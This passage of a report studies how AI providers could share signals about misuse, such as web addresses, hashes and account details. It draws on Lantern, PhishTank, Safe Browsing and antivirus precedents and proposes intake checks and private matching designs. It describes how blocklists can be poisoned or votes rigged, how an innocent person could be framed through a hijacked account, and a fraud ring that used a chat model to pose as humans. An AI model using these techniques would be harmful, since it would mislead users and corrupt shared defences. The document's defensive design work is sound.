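|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Even in Lantern, then, members mostly share signals about pages and files. But when the harm lies in how one person treats another, most of the signals are account information. It made up 2,283 of the 2,375 signals about grooming and 1,173 of the 1,215 about sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Much AI misuse is like grooming in that there may be no illegal file or public page to list. A service for AI providers could therefore easily end up depending on account information, the kind of signal that Lantern's members share least.

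Before uploading a signal to Lantern, a member must manually confirm that the signal relates to a breach of the member's rules against child sexual exploitation. Sharing must be lawful, consistent with the member's published terms, and necessary and proportionate. The member also attaches at least one standard tag that describes the signal. Lantern doesn't support automatic enforcement. The recipient must investigate for itself and may act only if it finds a breach of its own policies.

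One case shows why the explanation matters as much as the identifier. Meta shared signals from an investigation into a man who appeared to be paying for access to children. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 connected accounts. The Tech Coalition says the payments would have been difficult to link to child exploitation without Meta's signals and context.

Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 (31,485 elsewhere in the same document), 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, beyond any action the sender had already taken. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gave 102,082 accounts, 135,077 web addresses and 7,048 pieces of content for the year before. The account and web address figures fell steeply even though the number of companies reporting results rose from nine to 21. The Tech Coalition cautions that changes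 between years partly reflect how companies track results, and that the true totals may be higher because reporting is voluntary. But it also wants to reverse a decline in account information and reduce stale signals about activity that recipients have already dealt with, which suggests that sharing many signals doesn't guarantee results.

Manual review depends on the reviewers' discipline. Before the launch, BSR noted that most participants checked signals by hand but that others might act on them automatically. It also warned that signals lose context when they move between companies. If one company uploads every exchange containing a certain keyword, the others can't see what the people were talking about. A mistaken signal could shut someone out of several services at once. BSR expected more mistakes with grooming and sextortion than with abuse images, which have clearer definitions,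 and AI providers would mostly be sharing signals about less clearly defined misuse.

Lantern has little experience with AI providers' own signals so far. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-related content in 2025, up from 327, but all were web addresses submitted by social media companies. Most led to apps that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The Tech Coalition plans a working group for companies that offer AI services.

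### A fraud ring that uses two providers

In April 2026 Anthropic uncovered a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, the studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people in conversations with at least 25,000 users, although it advertised the service as fully human. It also used another company's model to suggest replies for the real people it paid to join the conversations, and an image model to make profile pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies.

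Suppose provider A supplies the chat model for a ring like this and bans it, while provider B supplies the image model.

A would do best to start by sharing the apps' names and web addresses. B can install an app, see that it advertises real people, and search its own records for accounts connected with those addresses. Anthropic published this kind of information about the studio. It also published the IP address of a proxy that carried the studio's traffic, and marked the address as observed in April 2026. B could look for customers who used the proxy around that date and treat any it found as leads.

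Hashes would help less. A could send hashes of the profile pictures, and if B keeps hashes of the images it produces, a match would identify the account that made them. But if the app resizes or compresses the pictures, the hashes no longer match. A hash of the app would be more useful to an app store than to B.

If the ring worked like the real studio, A would have no jailbreak to send. Anthropic says the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange.

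The studio had many throwaway accounts, but its employees also held some accounts themselves. A should send email addresses and card details from the employees' accounts first, since people are more likely to reuse their own details at B. If B finds a match, it can check whether that customer has been making profile pictures in bulk.

A's behaviour pattern might describe personas that never admit to being automated, avoid video calls and move each user through fixed stages of conversation. Another chat provider could search for this pattern, but B probably couldn't, because the ring uses B only for pictures. B would need its own pattern, such as one account generating thousands of portraits of people who don't exist.

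A should keep the conversations to itself. The studio's users were the victims, and some of them told the fictional people about serious illness or acute distress. The operator's instructions to the model would be safer to share, since they describe the scheme and needn't include anything the victims wrote.

Finally, A could send a short report explaining how the apps, accounts and pictures are connected. Without it, B might find the right account but see only a customer who makes a lot of portraits, as an advertising agency might.

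## Collecting reports and checking them

A shared service can't assume that the provider reporting a fraud ring is right. Some reporters make mistakes and a few lie. Feeding false reports into a shared service, so that it lists the innocent or clears the guilty, is known as poisoning. The older services check reports in four ways:

| Method | Speed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public voting (PhishTank) | Median of 15 hours in 2007 and 11 minutes in 2021 | Volunteers' time, much of it spent on duplicates | Confirms the real sites of little-known banks, and leaves hard cases undecided |
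| Paid analysts (take-down companies) | Seconds after a report arrives | Salaries | Not measured, but one person's mistake can go out unchallenged |
| Automated crawling (Safe Browsing) | Millions of pages a day | High to build, very low per page | Marks fewer than one harmless page in 1,000 as phishing |
| Decoy mailboxes (Spamhaus) | Under 20 seconds from detection to listing | Low per message, but some decoys take a year to prepare | Catches careless senders along with spammers |

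### The PhishTank crowd

Moore and Clayton's *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (2008) covers 200,908 web addresses that people submitted to PhishTank between February and September 2007. About 24,000 of the sites went offline before voting on them finished. Although 3,798 people submitted addresses or voted, PhishTank's 25 moderators cast 74% of the 881,511 votes.

Above about 30 votes, participation followed a power law, with the share of people who voted more than x times proportional to x^−0.65. Of the people who voted at least 30 times, roughly 23% voted more than 300 times and 5% more than 3,000 times, so the average of 232 votes per person describes the crowd poorly.

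Much of the voting on PhishTank went to duplicates. A gang known as rock-phish would buy one domain and put a slightly different web address in each spam message, and PhishTank held a separate vote on every address. These addresses made up 60% of submissions and received 62% of the votes.

The median address waited about 15 hours for a verdict, and the mean was 46 hours. Moore and Clayton compared four weeks of PhishTank's data with a take-down company's list. For ordinary phishing sites on both lists, PhishTank received the report 11 minutes earlier on average. But the company verified its reports within an average of 8 seconds, and PhishTank's verdict came about 16 hours after the company's. (The 8 seconds probably isn't how long it takes to judge a page. Moore and Clayton suspected that one employee often submitted and verified a site in a single step, in which case the checking happened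 before the clock started.)

The time PhishTank's volunteers take to reach a verdict has varied a lot. The median rose from over ten hours in March 2009 to over fifty in June, according to Google engineers Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (2010). In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021), Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh tracked 1,000 new submissions and found a median of 11 minutes, but volunteers reached a verdict on only 724. The other 276 included at least 119 phishing sites, which never entered the file that PhishTank distributes. Volunteers may vote quickly on the obvious cases and skip the rest, so the 11-minute median makes the service look better than it is.

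The verdicts were mostly right. Against roughly 171,000 confirmed addresses, Moore and Clayton found 42 verdicts that PhishTank later reversed. There were at least that many, because PhishTank overwrote reversed verdicts and kept no public record of them. Three of the 42 had cleared phishing sites. The other 39 were false positives: 30 real banks and nine scams of other kinds. PhishTank also wrongly confirmed ebay.com as a phishing site at some point. The original vote was unanimous in 12 of the 42 cases, so agreement among voters doesn't prove that they are right.

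People who rarely contributed were wrong far more often. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, 17% from people who submitted between 11 and 100, and 1.2% from the most active submitters. People with fewer than 100 submissions supplied under 7% of the addresses but 60% of the rejected ones. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found a similar pattern among employees who reported suspicious emails to their employer. Their reports were 68% accurate on average, and most of the people who were always wrong had reported only one email.

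Moore and Clayton also looked at 161 users who had cast most of their votes on disputed reports. These users voted on the same reports nearly ninety times as often as they would have by chance. Moore and Clayton thought this was more likely to come from honest people making the same mistakes than from collusion. Part of the overlap also comes from how the users were selected, since only about 3% of reports were disputed and these users all voted mostly on those.

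### How an attacker could rig the vote

Moore and Clayton described two attackers who might want to manipulate PhishTank. The first wants to protect her own phishing sites, so she votes "not phishing" whenever somebody reports one of them. She has no loyalty to other criminals and will vote against their sites. The second wants to discredit PhishTank, so he submits the sites of real banks and shops, votes that they are phishing, and perhaps also votes that some actual phishing sites are safe.

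The obvious defences don't stop either of them.

- **A cap on votes.** This would mainly silence the moderators, who cast about 26,000 votes each on average. An attacker could get around it with a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many independent participants. Many phishers control networks of hijacked computers, so they could probably defeat even a strict rule of one vote per person.
- **A reputation threshold.** PhishTank's developers told Moore and Clayton that they ignored people's votes until they had voted correctly a certain number of times. But 97% of submissions were real phishing. Someone who voted yes every time, without looking, would earn 100 correct votes in about 103 attempts. She could even do it without exposing any new phishing site, by voting only on rock-phish duplicates, which software can easily recognise.
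- **A limit on the number of errors.** The most active submitter, an anti-phishing organisation, also had the most rejected submissions, 578 out of more than 90,000. A fixed limit would have thrown out PhishTank's largest contributor for being wrong less than 1% of the time.
- **A limit on the error rate.** Attackers can pad their records with easy votes. If PhishTank banned anyone who was wrong more than 5% of the time, someone who otherwise always voted yes could still cast about one malicious vote in 50. Excluding everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would also have removed 44% of submitters, along with 8,433 valid reports.

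False reports often come from people who also send good ones. *Cybersecurity Misinformation Detection on Social Media* (2021) identified 148 Twitter users who had posted false phishing reports, 124 of whom had also posted true ones.

Reputation and error limits are flawed because they give full credit for easy answers. Moore and Clayton conclude that the right vote should be hard to guess. In the 2021 sample, 88% of the verdicts were "phishing", so voting "phishing" every time would still have worked quite well.

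It's unclear whether showing more of the voting would help. PhishTank hides the running tally until a person has voted, so that early votes don't sway later ones. *PhishChain* (2022) proposes a public record of every vote and an algorithm that gives some voters more weight. In its demonstration, one page's score fell from 0.64 to 0.35 after a single vote, but the page still counted as phishing because the score was above zero. Outsiders could audit such a record, but an attacker could also use it to see how many more votes would change the result.

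Crowdsourcing can still work. *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2012) examines Web of Trust, which relies on users' ratings of websites. Participation was also very uneven, but Web of Trust had taken several measures against manipulation, and it identified more bad domains than three automated services did. For PhishTank, *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (Moore, 2008) suggests relying only on the moderators whenever the service suspects an attack. PhishTank would then have a few known contributors, and AI providers would probably build a service like that anyway.

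### Analysts, crawlers and decoys

Paid analysts avoid the delays of voting, and an attacker can't join them by registering an account. Their accuracy is unclear. The take-down company's feed contained no record of rejected reports, so Moore and Clayton couldn't compare its errors with PhishTank's.

Google's crawler examined far more pages than any team of analysts could. In 2009 it received about five million web addresses a day from spam in Gmail and about a thousand from users. It dropped any address on a hand-made list of 2,778 well-known safe sites and opened as many of the remaining pages as it had capacity for in an automated browser. It then gave each page a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be phishing. The score depended on the web address, where the site was hosted and what was on the page. Google automatically listed pages that scored above 0.5, except for popular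 pages, which a person had to review first.

Whittaker and colleagues report a false-positive rate well below 0.1%. It had to be that low, because only about 1% of the pages were phishing. Their three-month sample contained about 104,000 phishing pages and 9.3 million others. Suppose a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) catches 90% of the phishing pages:

- If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless pages, it lists about 93,000 phishing pages and 9,300 harmless ones, so about 9% of its list is wrong.
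- If it wrongly flags 3%, which was the rate of an earlier research system, it lists about 279,000 harmless pages, and three quarters of its list is wrong.

*PhreshPhish* (2025) finds that existing phishing datasets make classifiers look better than they are, because their proportions of phishing pages are unrealistic and their training and test data overlap.

Google also trained the classifier on its own published list, so a wrong listing could lead the classifier to make more. To break this feedback loop, people checked user reports of phishing pages and errors, which made up less than 1% of the input. Google also capped each domain at 150 addresses a week in the training data to make it harder to poison. Even so, one campaign spread over hundreds of domains made up about half of the phishing examples. A crawler can also assess only the page it receives, which may differ from the one a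 victim sees.

Decoy mailboxes work differently, because they receive the sender's mail directly. The strongest evidence comes from addresses that nobody has ever used or published. Spamhaus' *Spamtraps* describes several weaker kinds. Some use misspelt versions of popular mail domains and receive a lot of real mail because of typing errors, so their owners generally give them less weight. Others are abandoned addresses that an internet provider has turned back on, often after rejecting all their mail for a year or more. Word to the Wise's *What Spamtraps Tell Us* (2025) treats mail to a never-used address as a sign that the sender bought a mailing list, and mail to an abandoned one as a sign that the sender has started using old addresses again. A sender who reuses old addresses is careless but may well be a legitimate business.

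AI providers could use all of these methods except public voting, which doesn't work for private conversations. Analysts and classifiers can both examine conversations inside the provider that holds them. But if one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, a classifier with the error rates in the first example would flag slightly more honest accounts than fraudulent ones, so a flag alone doesn't justify sending a customer's details to competitors.

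A provider could also set decoys, for example by leaving a working access key in public code. Anyone who uses the key knows that it isn't theirs. But some of them will be security researchers testing whether it works, so a single request is much weaker evidence of misuse than a week of heavy use.

### When members copy one another

Antivirus companies are a useful precedent for a small group of known competitors that share findings. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to mark it as malicious, and then uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to Kaspersky analyst Kalkuhl (2010).

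Kaspersky then ran a larger test with 20 harmless files, ten of which it deliberately flagged as malicious. It reported that after ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging these files too. ESET, a rival that was not among the 14, points out in *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) that several of the companies flagged only one or two of the files.

False detections can spread without anyone lying. Boris Sharov, the head of the antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at once. A week later half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web never had.

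Members can also come under suspicion of poisoning each other's data, and a service can't clear an innocent member if it can't trace false reports to their source. In 2015 anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had doctored files to trick competitors into flagging clean software. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied this and said that it had been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. Leading antivirus companies met privately about the incidents in October 2013, but Kaspersky said in 2015 that it was still unclear who was responsible.

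One objection to rechecking everything is that sharing would then save very little work. Kurt Wismer, commenting on the KrebsOnSecurity article, argued that companies working together should divide up the samples instead of all analysing the same ones. That seems right, but members can rely on each other's checks without counting one check several times. Suppose two providers each wrongly accuse 2% of the innocent customers they investigate. If their errors are independent, both will accuse the same innocent customer 0.04% of the time. If one copies the other, the rate stays at 2%, and the report appears to have been confirmed.

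Researchers who combine antivirus verdicts already allow for products copying one another. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites a study that rescanned 14,000 malware samples every day for over a year and found widespread copying. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for naming malware families, counts matching answers from related products as a single vote. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (2022) found that scanners' verdicts were more closely correlated for phishing than for malware, and recommends requiring more detections before treating a page as phishing.

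### Getting an innocent person listed

A service for AI providers might have a dozen members, all companies that the operator knows and has contracts with. This would make a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many members, much harder than on PhishTank.

But each member then matters more. A careless provider might upload its classifier's raw output as though someone had reviewed it. An intruder who stole a provider's upload credentials could list thousands of people overnight under a trusted name. A self-interested provider could report a reseller that undercuts its prices, or stay quiet about a large customer it doesn't want to lose.

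An outsider can get an innocent person listed without breaking into the service. Suppose someone wants to cut a journalist off from AI models. He logs into her account with a stolen password and asks the model to write ransomware until the provider bans the account. A reviewer correctly confirms the misuse, and the provider reports her email address and payment card to the service. The service now lists the wrong person, even though everyone at the provider was honest and careful about the conversation.

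He may not even need her password. If a provider doesn't check that people control the email address they sign up with, he can open an account with hers, then do the same at a second provider. The two reports would be independent, so a rule against copied reports wouldn't catch this. They would confirm that somebody misused two models under her name, but not that she did it.

Before it reports personal details, a provider should therefore look for signs of a takeover, such as a login from a new country or a sudden change in how the account is used. It could also hold those details back for two weeks, to give the real owner time to complain or dispute a card payment. The delay would let some offenders open new accounts elsewhere, but the provider could still share the behaviour pattern immediately, since that doesn't name anyone.

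### An intake procedure

The operator of a service for AI providers usually can't see the conversation behind a report, so it has to rely on the reporting member's check. It can still insist on knowing what that check involved. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. **Require evidence.** The member says which of its rules the customer broke, when this happened, what the reviewer saw, and why it thinks the signal belongs to the offender. It keeps the underlying records in case someone challenges the report. The operator returns incomplete reports.

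2. **Grade the misuse and the identity separately.** The journalist's case would get a high grade for misuse and a low one for identity. The service shouldn't list personal details with a low grade in either column. Recipients can use the grades to decide how to respond to a match.

| Confidence | That misuse took place | That the details belong to the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Software flagged it and nobody has looked | The customer typed them in and nobody has checked, or there are signs of a takeover |
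| Medium | A trained reviewer confirmed it | The customer proved control of them, for example by entering a code sent to the phone |
| High | Evidence from outside the conversation also supports it | The provider has also looked for a takeover and found no sign of one |

3. **Label the source.** Each report names the member that sent it and says whether the finding came from the member's own detection, another member's signal or an outside tip. Without this label, the operator can't recognise copied reports.

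4. **Merge duplicates.** A fraud network with 5,000 accounts should be one case with 5,000 accounts attached. If the service counted it as 5,000 correct reports, a member could build up an excellent record from one easy case, much as an attacker could with rock-phish addresses on PhishTank.

5. **Send widely shared signals to a person.** Google required a manual review before it listed a popular page. The equivalent here is a network address or payment card that matches many unrelated accounts, such as a university's connection or a company card.

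6. **Don't count an echo as confirmation.** If provider B bans a customer only because provider A reported them, the service still has one report. If A's signal leads B to search its own records and B finds misuse there, that is new evidence of misuse, and the service should record it as prompted by A. It raises the identity grade only if B also has separate evidence of who was using the account.

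7. **Set an expiry date.** Reasonable starting points might be one day for a phishing address, a week for a network address, three months for a behaviour pattern and six months for an email address or card. A member can renew a signal by showing recent evidence. Expiry should be automatic, because status labels are unreliable: Saha Roy and colleagues found that PhishTank was wrong about whether a site was online in 33% of cases.

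8. **Audit the members.** An auditor with access to the members' records checks a random sample of each one's reports. If 300 reports contain no errors, the member's true error rate is probably below 1%. The auditor should also slip harmless test cases into reviewers' queues, so that a reviewer who approves everything gets caught. A volume limit is useful here too, even though it would have failed at PhishTank, because a member can't get around it by registering new accounts. If a provider that normally sends 50 reports a day suddenly sends 5,000, the operator should hold them and phone someone there.

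## Distributing signals without exposing users

After a report passes the intake checks, the operator has to share the signal with the other members. It could keep the list private and answer members' queries. But if provider B asks whether anna@example.com is listed, the operator learns that Anna is B's customer, and after a year of such queries it would know a large share of B's customers. The operator could instead distribute copies of the list. B could then check Anna's address without telling anyone, but everyone with a copy could see who had been reported, and an offender who obtained one could see which of his accounts the providers had found.

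Google has largely solved the problem of distributing signals about web addresses without exposing users. Its solution relies on the huge number of web pages, so it fails for email addresses and phone numbers.

### How Chrome checks a page

In the first version of Safe Browsing, the browser simply sent Google the full address of the page. Developers can still choose this method, though Google's *Overview* warns them that it gives the address no confidentiality. Chrome's standard mode has used a more private method since March 2024. Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015), in *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing*, use the address petsymposium.org/2016/cfp.php as an example, a page that invites papers for a privacy conference. When a user opens it today, roughly this happens:

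1. Chrome splits the address into progressively shorter versions, ending with petsymposium.org/, because Google may have listed a folder or the whole site.
2. It computes a 32-byte hash of each version. If one of the hashes is on a downloaded list of sites that are probably safe, Chrome skips the live check and only consults a downloaded list of threats.
3. Otherwise it cuts each hash to its first 4 bytes. For the full address these are e70ee6d1, written in hexadecimal.
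4. It encrypts these prefixes so that only Google can read them, and sends them to a relay run by another company, Fastly.
5. The relay removes the user's IP address and forwards the prefixes to Google, mixed with requests from other users.
6. Google decrypts the prefixes and returns the full hash of every listed address that begins with one of them.
7. Chrome compares these with its own full hashes, on the user's device, and shows a warning if it finds a match.

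Fastly therefore sees the IP address but not the prefixes, which Google receives without the address. If the live check keeps failing, Chrome temporarily falls back on the downloaded list.

In the older method, Chrome downloaded the prefixes of all listed addresses and contacted Google only when a page matched one of them. With about 3 million entries on the list, a harmless address had a 1 in 1,400 chance of sharing a prefix with one of them, according to Educated Guesswork's *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?*, and because the browser tests several versions of each address, it would contact Google for about one page in every few hundred.

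Checking pages against a downloaded list was good for privacy, but if Google listed a page after the last download, the browser had no prefix for it and didn't ask Google about it. Most unsafe sites last only minutes, so this left a large gap in protection. Google's *Migration From V4* attributes 25 to 30% of missed phishing protection to stale lists.

Live checks close most of this gap, but Chrome now contacts Google about most unfamiliar pages. Without the relay, this would have greatly weakened users' privacy. Mozilla has been more cautious. CyberInsider's *Firefox 147 tightens web security, reduces data sharing with Google* reports that Firefox 147 adopted the new version of Safe Browsing in a mode that still relies on a local list.

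### What the prefixes give away

Gerbet and colleagues studied the older method, which had no relay. A 4-byte prefix has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. Google knew of a trillion web addresses in 2008, so each prefix matched 233 of them on average, and Gerbet and colleagues calculated that no prefix would match more than 443. By 2013 Google knew of 60 trillion addresses, and the maximum had risen to 14,757. Somebody who sees one prefix can't tell which of the matching pages the user opened.

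But the browser may send several prefixes for one page. If Google receives the prefixes for both petsymposium.org/2016/cfp.php and petsymposium.org/, the chance that an unrelated page produces the same pair is 1 in 2^64. Only related pages on the same site are likely to produce the same pair, and the researchers found no such overlap on about 60% of a million popular sites. Two prefixes would identify any page on those sites.

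Google could also combine requests over time, because the browser sent a cookie with each one. A user who visits a conference's call for papers and soon after its submission page is probably planning to submit a paper. Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019) makes the same criticism. Hiding each page among thousands of others doesn't help much if the operator can link one person's requests.

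A dishonest operator could also add the prefixes of pages it wanted to watch, and browsers would then report every visit to those pages. Gerbet and colleagues found 159 prefixes in Google's lists with no matching full hash. In the phishing list of the Russian company Yandex, which copied Google's design, 31,325 of 31,593 prefixes had none. This shows that browsers would accept a prefix without a matching full hash. It doesn't prove that Yandex tracked anyone, because the cause may have been a software error, a slow update or deliberate noise to confuse attackers.

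The relay fixes the most important part of this problem. Google may still work out that somebody read the call for papers, but it no longer knows who, and it can't easily connect that request with a later one. Browser makers can also make the page harder to identify, because Google's *Real Time Mode* allows them to send each prefix in a separate request or add random decoy prefixes, up to a total of 30 prefixes per request.

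However, this protection only works if Google and Fastly do not pool what they know. Users must also use the same encryption key, since a server that gave one user a different key could recognise all of that user's requests. When Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) audited WhatsApp's Private Processing, which also uses a relay, they listed changes to the key among the ways to identify users. Thomson and Wood point out in *RFC 9458*, the standard for such relays, that a relay is only useful if the requests themselves carry nothing that links them, such as a login.

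### Why the method fails for people

The privacy of a prefix depends on how many real items share it:

| Item | Number | Average per 4-byte prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses known to Google, 2013 | 60 trillion | 13,970 |
| Web addresses known to Google, 2008 | 1 trillion | 233 |
| Possible ten-digit phone numbers | 10 billion | 2.3 |
| Email addresses (assumed) | 5 billion | 1.2 |

The figure for email addresses is an assumption, but doubling it would change little. At 5 billion, about 31% of email addresses would have a prefix to themselves, and nearly nine in ten would share theirs with at most two others, so sending the prefix of Anna's address would be almost the same as sending the address.

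A relay doesn't solve the method's privacy problem, because it hides only who is asking. That protects a Chrome user checking a page, but when provider B checks a customer, the sensitive fact is the customer's identity, and the prefix contains that information. The operator would still learn that Anna uses one of a dozen AI companies.

A shorter prefix would reveal less about a single identifier, but B would probably want to check both Anna's email address and her phone number. Services that check for leaked passwords use 20-bit prefixes, and *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019) explains that a shorter prefix reveals less but makes each answer longer. For a small list, the answers would stay short. With 2-byte prefixes, about 76,000 email addresses would share each value, and a list of 100,000 offenders would return one or two hashes per request. But two 2-byte prefixes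 together have 4.3 billion possible values, so an operator with a marketing database that links email addresses to phone numbers could identify Anna about as easily as before. Gerbet and colleagues found the same weakness with web pages.

The answers are also a problem, because in step 6 Google returns full hashes, and in a list of people each hash would belong to an accused person. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash every likely input and see which one matches. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues did this for all 118 billion mobile numbers that they considered possible worldwide, in under 150 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, all ten-digit numbers would take about 13 seconds. Researchers also recovered a volunteer's name from its hash in a few seconds by running through a directory of Australian names, in a demonstration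 described in *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018).

Even hashed web addresses can be guessed if the list is small and stable. A German agency distributed a secret list of about 3,000 addresses as hashes, and hackers recovered 99% of them, according to Gerbet and colleagues.

A hashed list of banned customers is not anonymous. In 2024 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warned companies against claiming that hashing makes data anonymous. In an earlier case, it alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would match them to users. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking therapy and used this to target advertising.

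### Matching people privately

**Keyed hashing** mixes a long secret number, the key, into every hash. An outsider who obtains the list can no longer test guesses without also guessing the key. *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) estimates that a million graphics cards would need about 6 × 10^53 years to try every 256-bit key.

Members need the key to check their own customers, so an employee at any member could use it to hash all ten-digit phone numbers and find the accused ones within minutes. A better arrangement gives the key to a separate key holder and uses a technique called blinding. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes the technique. Provider B converts Anna's email address into a number x, picks a random number r, and sends x^r to the key holder. The key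 holder raises this to the power of its secret key K and returns x^(rK). B then removes r and is left with x^K, the keyed version of Anna's address. They work in a number system where nobody can feasibly recover K from x^K, so B still doesn't know the key. The key holder has seen only a random-looking number.

Meta uses blinding to check links in encrypted Messenger chats, but *How Advanced Browsing Protection Works in Messenger* (2026) shows that a large service may need other protections too. The app still has to send a 2-byte value that identifies which part of the list the server should search. Meta hides this value by encrypting it for an isolated machine, disguising which parts of memory that machine reads, making all answers the same length and sending everything through a relay. When Meta described the system in March 2026, it hadn't yet published what outside researchers need to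 verify the isolated machine. Meta checks links on a server partly because its list is too large and changes too often to send to phones, and partly because publishing the list could help attackers.

**Private information retrieval** lets someone query a list without the server learning which entry they asked for. Checklist, a 2021 system designed for Safe Browsing, needed 3.3 times the communication and 9.8 times the server computing of the ordinary method, according to Educated Guesswork. That overhead is serious for a browser. An AI provider that checked each customer once, at sign-up, could probably tolerate it, but downloading the whole list would take less computing. A list of 100,000 keyed hashes at 32 bytes each takes up 3.2 megabytes, so every member can download it and search its own copy.

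**Private set intersection** lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else about each other's lists. Arpaci and colleagues extend it to many parties, who learn only which items appear on at least a chosen number of lists. If that threshold is two, the members use a shared key, hidden from the body that does the matching, to turn each IP address into a straight line through zero with a random-looking slope. Member 1 submits the line's height at position 1, member 2 its height at position 2, and so on. If two members hold the same address, their points lie on a single line through zero, which almost never happens with different addresses. The matching body can therefore tell which members share an address without learning the address itself. With a threshold of three, the line becomes a curve that takes three points to determine.

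In one test, 33 institutions compared sets of up to 144,045 IP addresses each in 170 seconds. The previous best method would have taken several days. This is fast enough for an hourly comparison but too slow for checking a customer during sign-up. It also gets harder with size, and Hagen and colleagues judged private set intersection not yet efficient enough for apps with billions of users.

The simple version also depends on every member keeping the shared key from the matching body. In every version, a member can add guessed items to its own list to find out whether others hold them.

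**A trusted intermediary** receives everything in readable form and tells members about matches. This is the simplest option, and many organisations use it. In a Canadian programme, 106 research and educational institutions send their network logs to CANARIE, which runs the national research network, so that it can spot IP addresses that contact several of them. Analysts at an intermediary can notice a misspelt address or a card that belongs to a whole company, which matching software would miss. But as Arpaci and colleagues object, CANARIE receives far more data than it needs, which also makes it harder to comply with data protection law. An intermediary for AI providers would hold a register of who uses which AI model, and one break-in could expose all of it.

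### A design for AI providers

Much of Safe Browsing's design exists because phones have little storage and their owners' browsing is private. AI providers have data centres and don't need to hide an interest in phishing pages. The operator can therefore send every member the full list of web addresses, file hashes and malicious servers' IP addresses, and push each new entry within seconds. Members can then check their own copy instead of querying the operator, so they don't need relays or hash prefixes.

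Email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards need more protection. A reasonable design would split the work between the operator and an independent key holder:

1. Provider A bans a customer, obtains keyed hashes of the customer's details from the key holder, and sends them to the operator with the evidence grades and expiry date.
2. The operator adds the hashes to the list and sends the update to every member. It can merge duplicates because the same email address always gives the same hash.
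3. Provider B obtains keyed hashes for its own customers in the same way and searches its copy of the list.
4. If B finds a match, it asks the operator whether the entry is still valid before doing anything else.

The last step copies a feature of the older Safe Browsing that let Google withdraw a mistaken listing at once by returning no full hash when a browser requested one. With only a downloaded list, each member would keep a wrong entry until installing the next update.

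All members must format the details the same way before hashing them, or the hashes of Anna@Example.com and anna@example.com won't match. Matching cards may require help from payment companies, since many online businesses store only a token instead of the card number.

The key holder should replace the key about every six months and destroy the old one. Members would then have to resubmit the entries they still stand behind. It's a nuisance, but nobody could use an old copy of the list to check new customers.

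The design fails if the key holder colludes with even one member, because together they have both the key and the list. The key holder would also learn roughly how many customers each member signs up. Competitors shouldn't know this about each other, so the key holder can't be a member. An auditing firm or a university might hold the key. For a pilot with two or three providers and a few hundred cases, a trusted intermediary would be quicker to set up and probably safe enough, provided it deletes the data afterwards. It would be a poor choice for checking hundreds of millions of customers.

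Customers' network addresses are the best candidate for private set intersection, which would let providers reveal to each other only the addresses their lists share. One provider's list of addresses behind banned accounts includes those of many innocent households. An address on three providers' lists is more likely to belong to a proxy service, though it could still belong to a university.

### Who may see what

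Security teams usually mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. RED information is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients may share AMBER information, where necessary, within their organisation and with its clients, but AMBER+STRICT information only within the organisation. GREEN information can circulate in the wider security community but not in public, and CLEAR information has no limits on sharing.

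A service for AI providers could use these labels as follows:

| Signal | How to distribute it | Who sees it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished threat report | Publish it | Anyone | CLEAR |
| Web address, file hash, server's IP address | Send the full list | Members' software and security staff | GREEN |
| Jailbreak prompt, behaviour pattern | Send in full | Named security staff at each member | AMBER+STRICT |
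| Customer's network address | Private set intersection | Investigators at the members that already hold it | AMBER+STRICT |
| Email address, phone number, payment card | Keyed hashes | Matching software, and investigators after a match | AMBER+STRICT |
| Extract from a conversation | Send directly, on request | One investigator working on the case | RED |

Jailbreak prompts and behaviour patterns need narrow circulation even though they name nobody. Other people could use a leaked jailbreak until every member had repaired its model, and a distiller who saw the pattern for their own traffic could reword their requests the same day. Plain TLP:AMBER would be risky here because it lets members share signals with their clients, and an AI provider's clients include resellers, some of which serve the distillers that a behaviour pattern describes.

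The labels depend on recipients' good behaviour and can't stop an employee from forwarding a file. They also cover only who may see a signal, so each report needs a separate note on what recipients may use it for. For example, a member that joins to catch fraudsters shouldn't use the list to vet job applicants.

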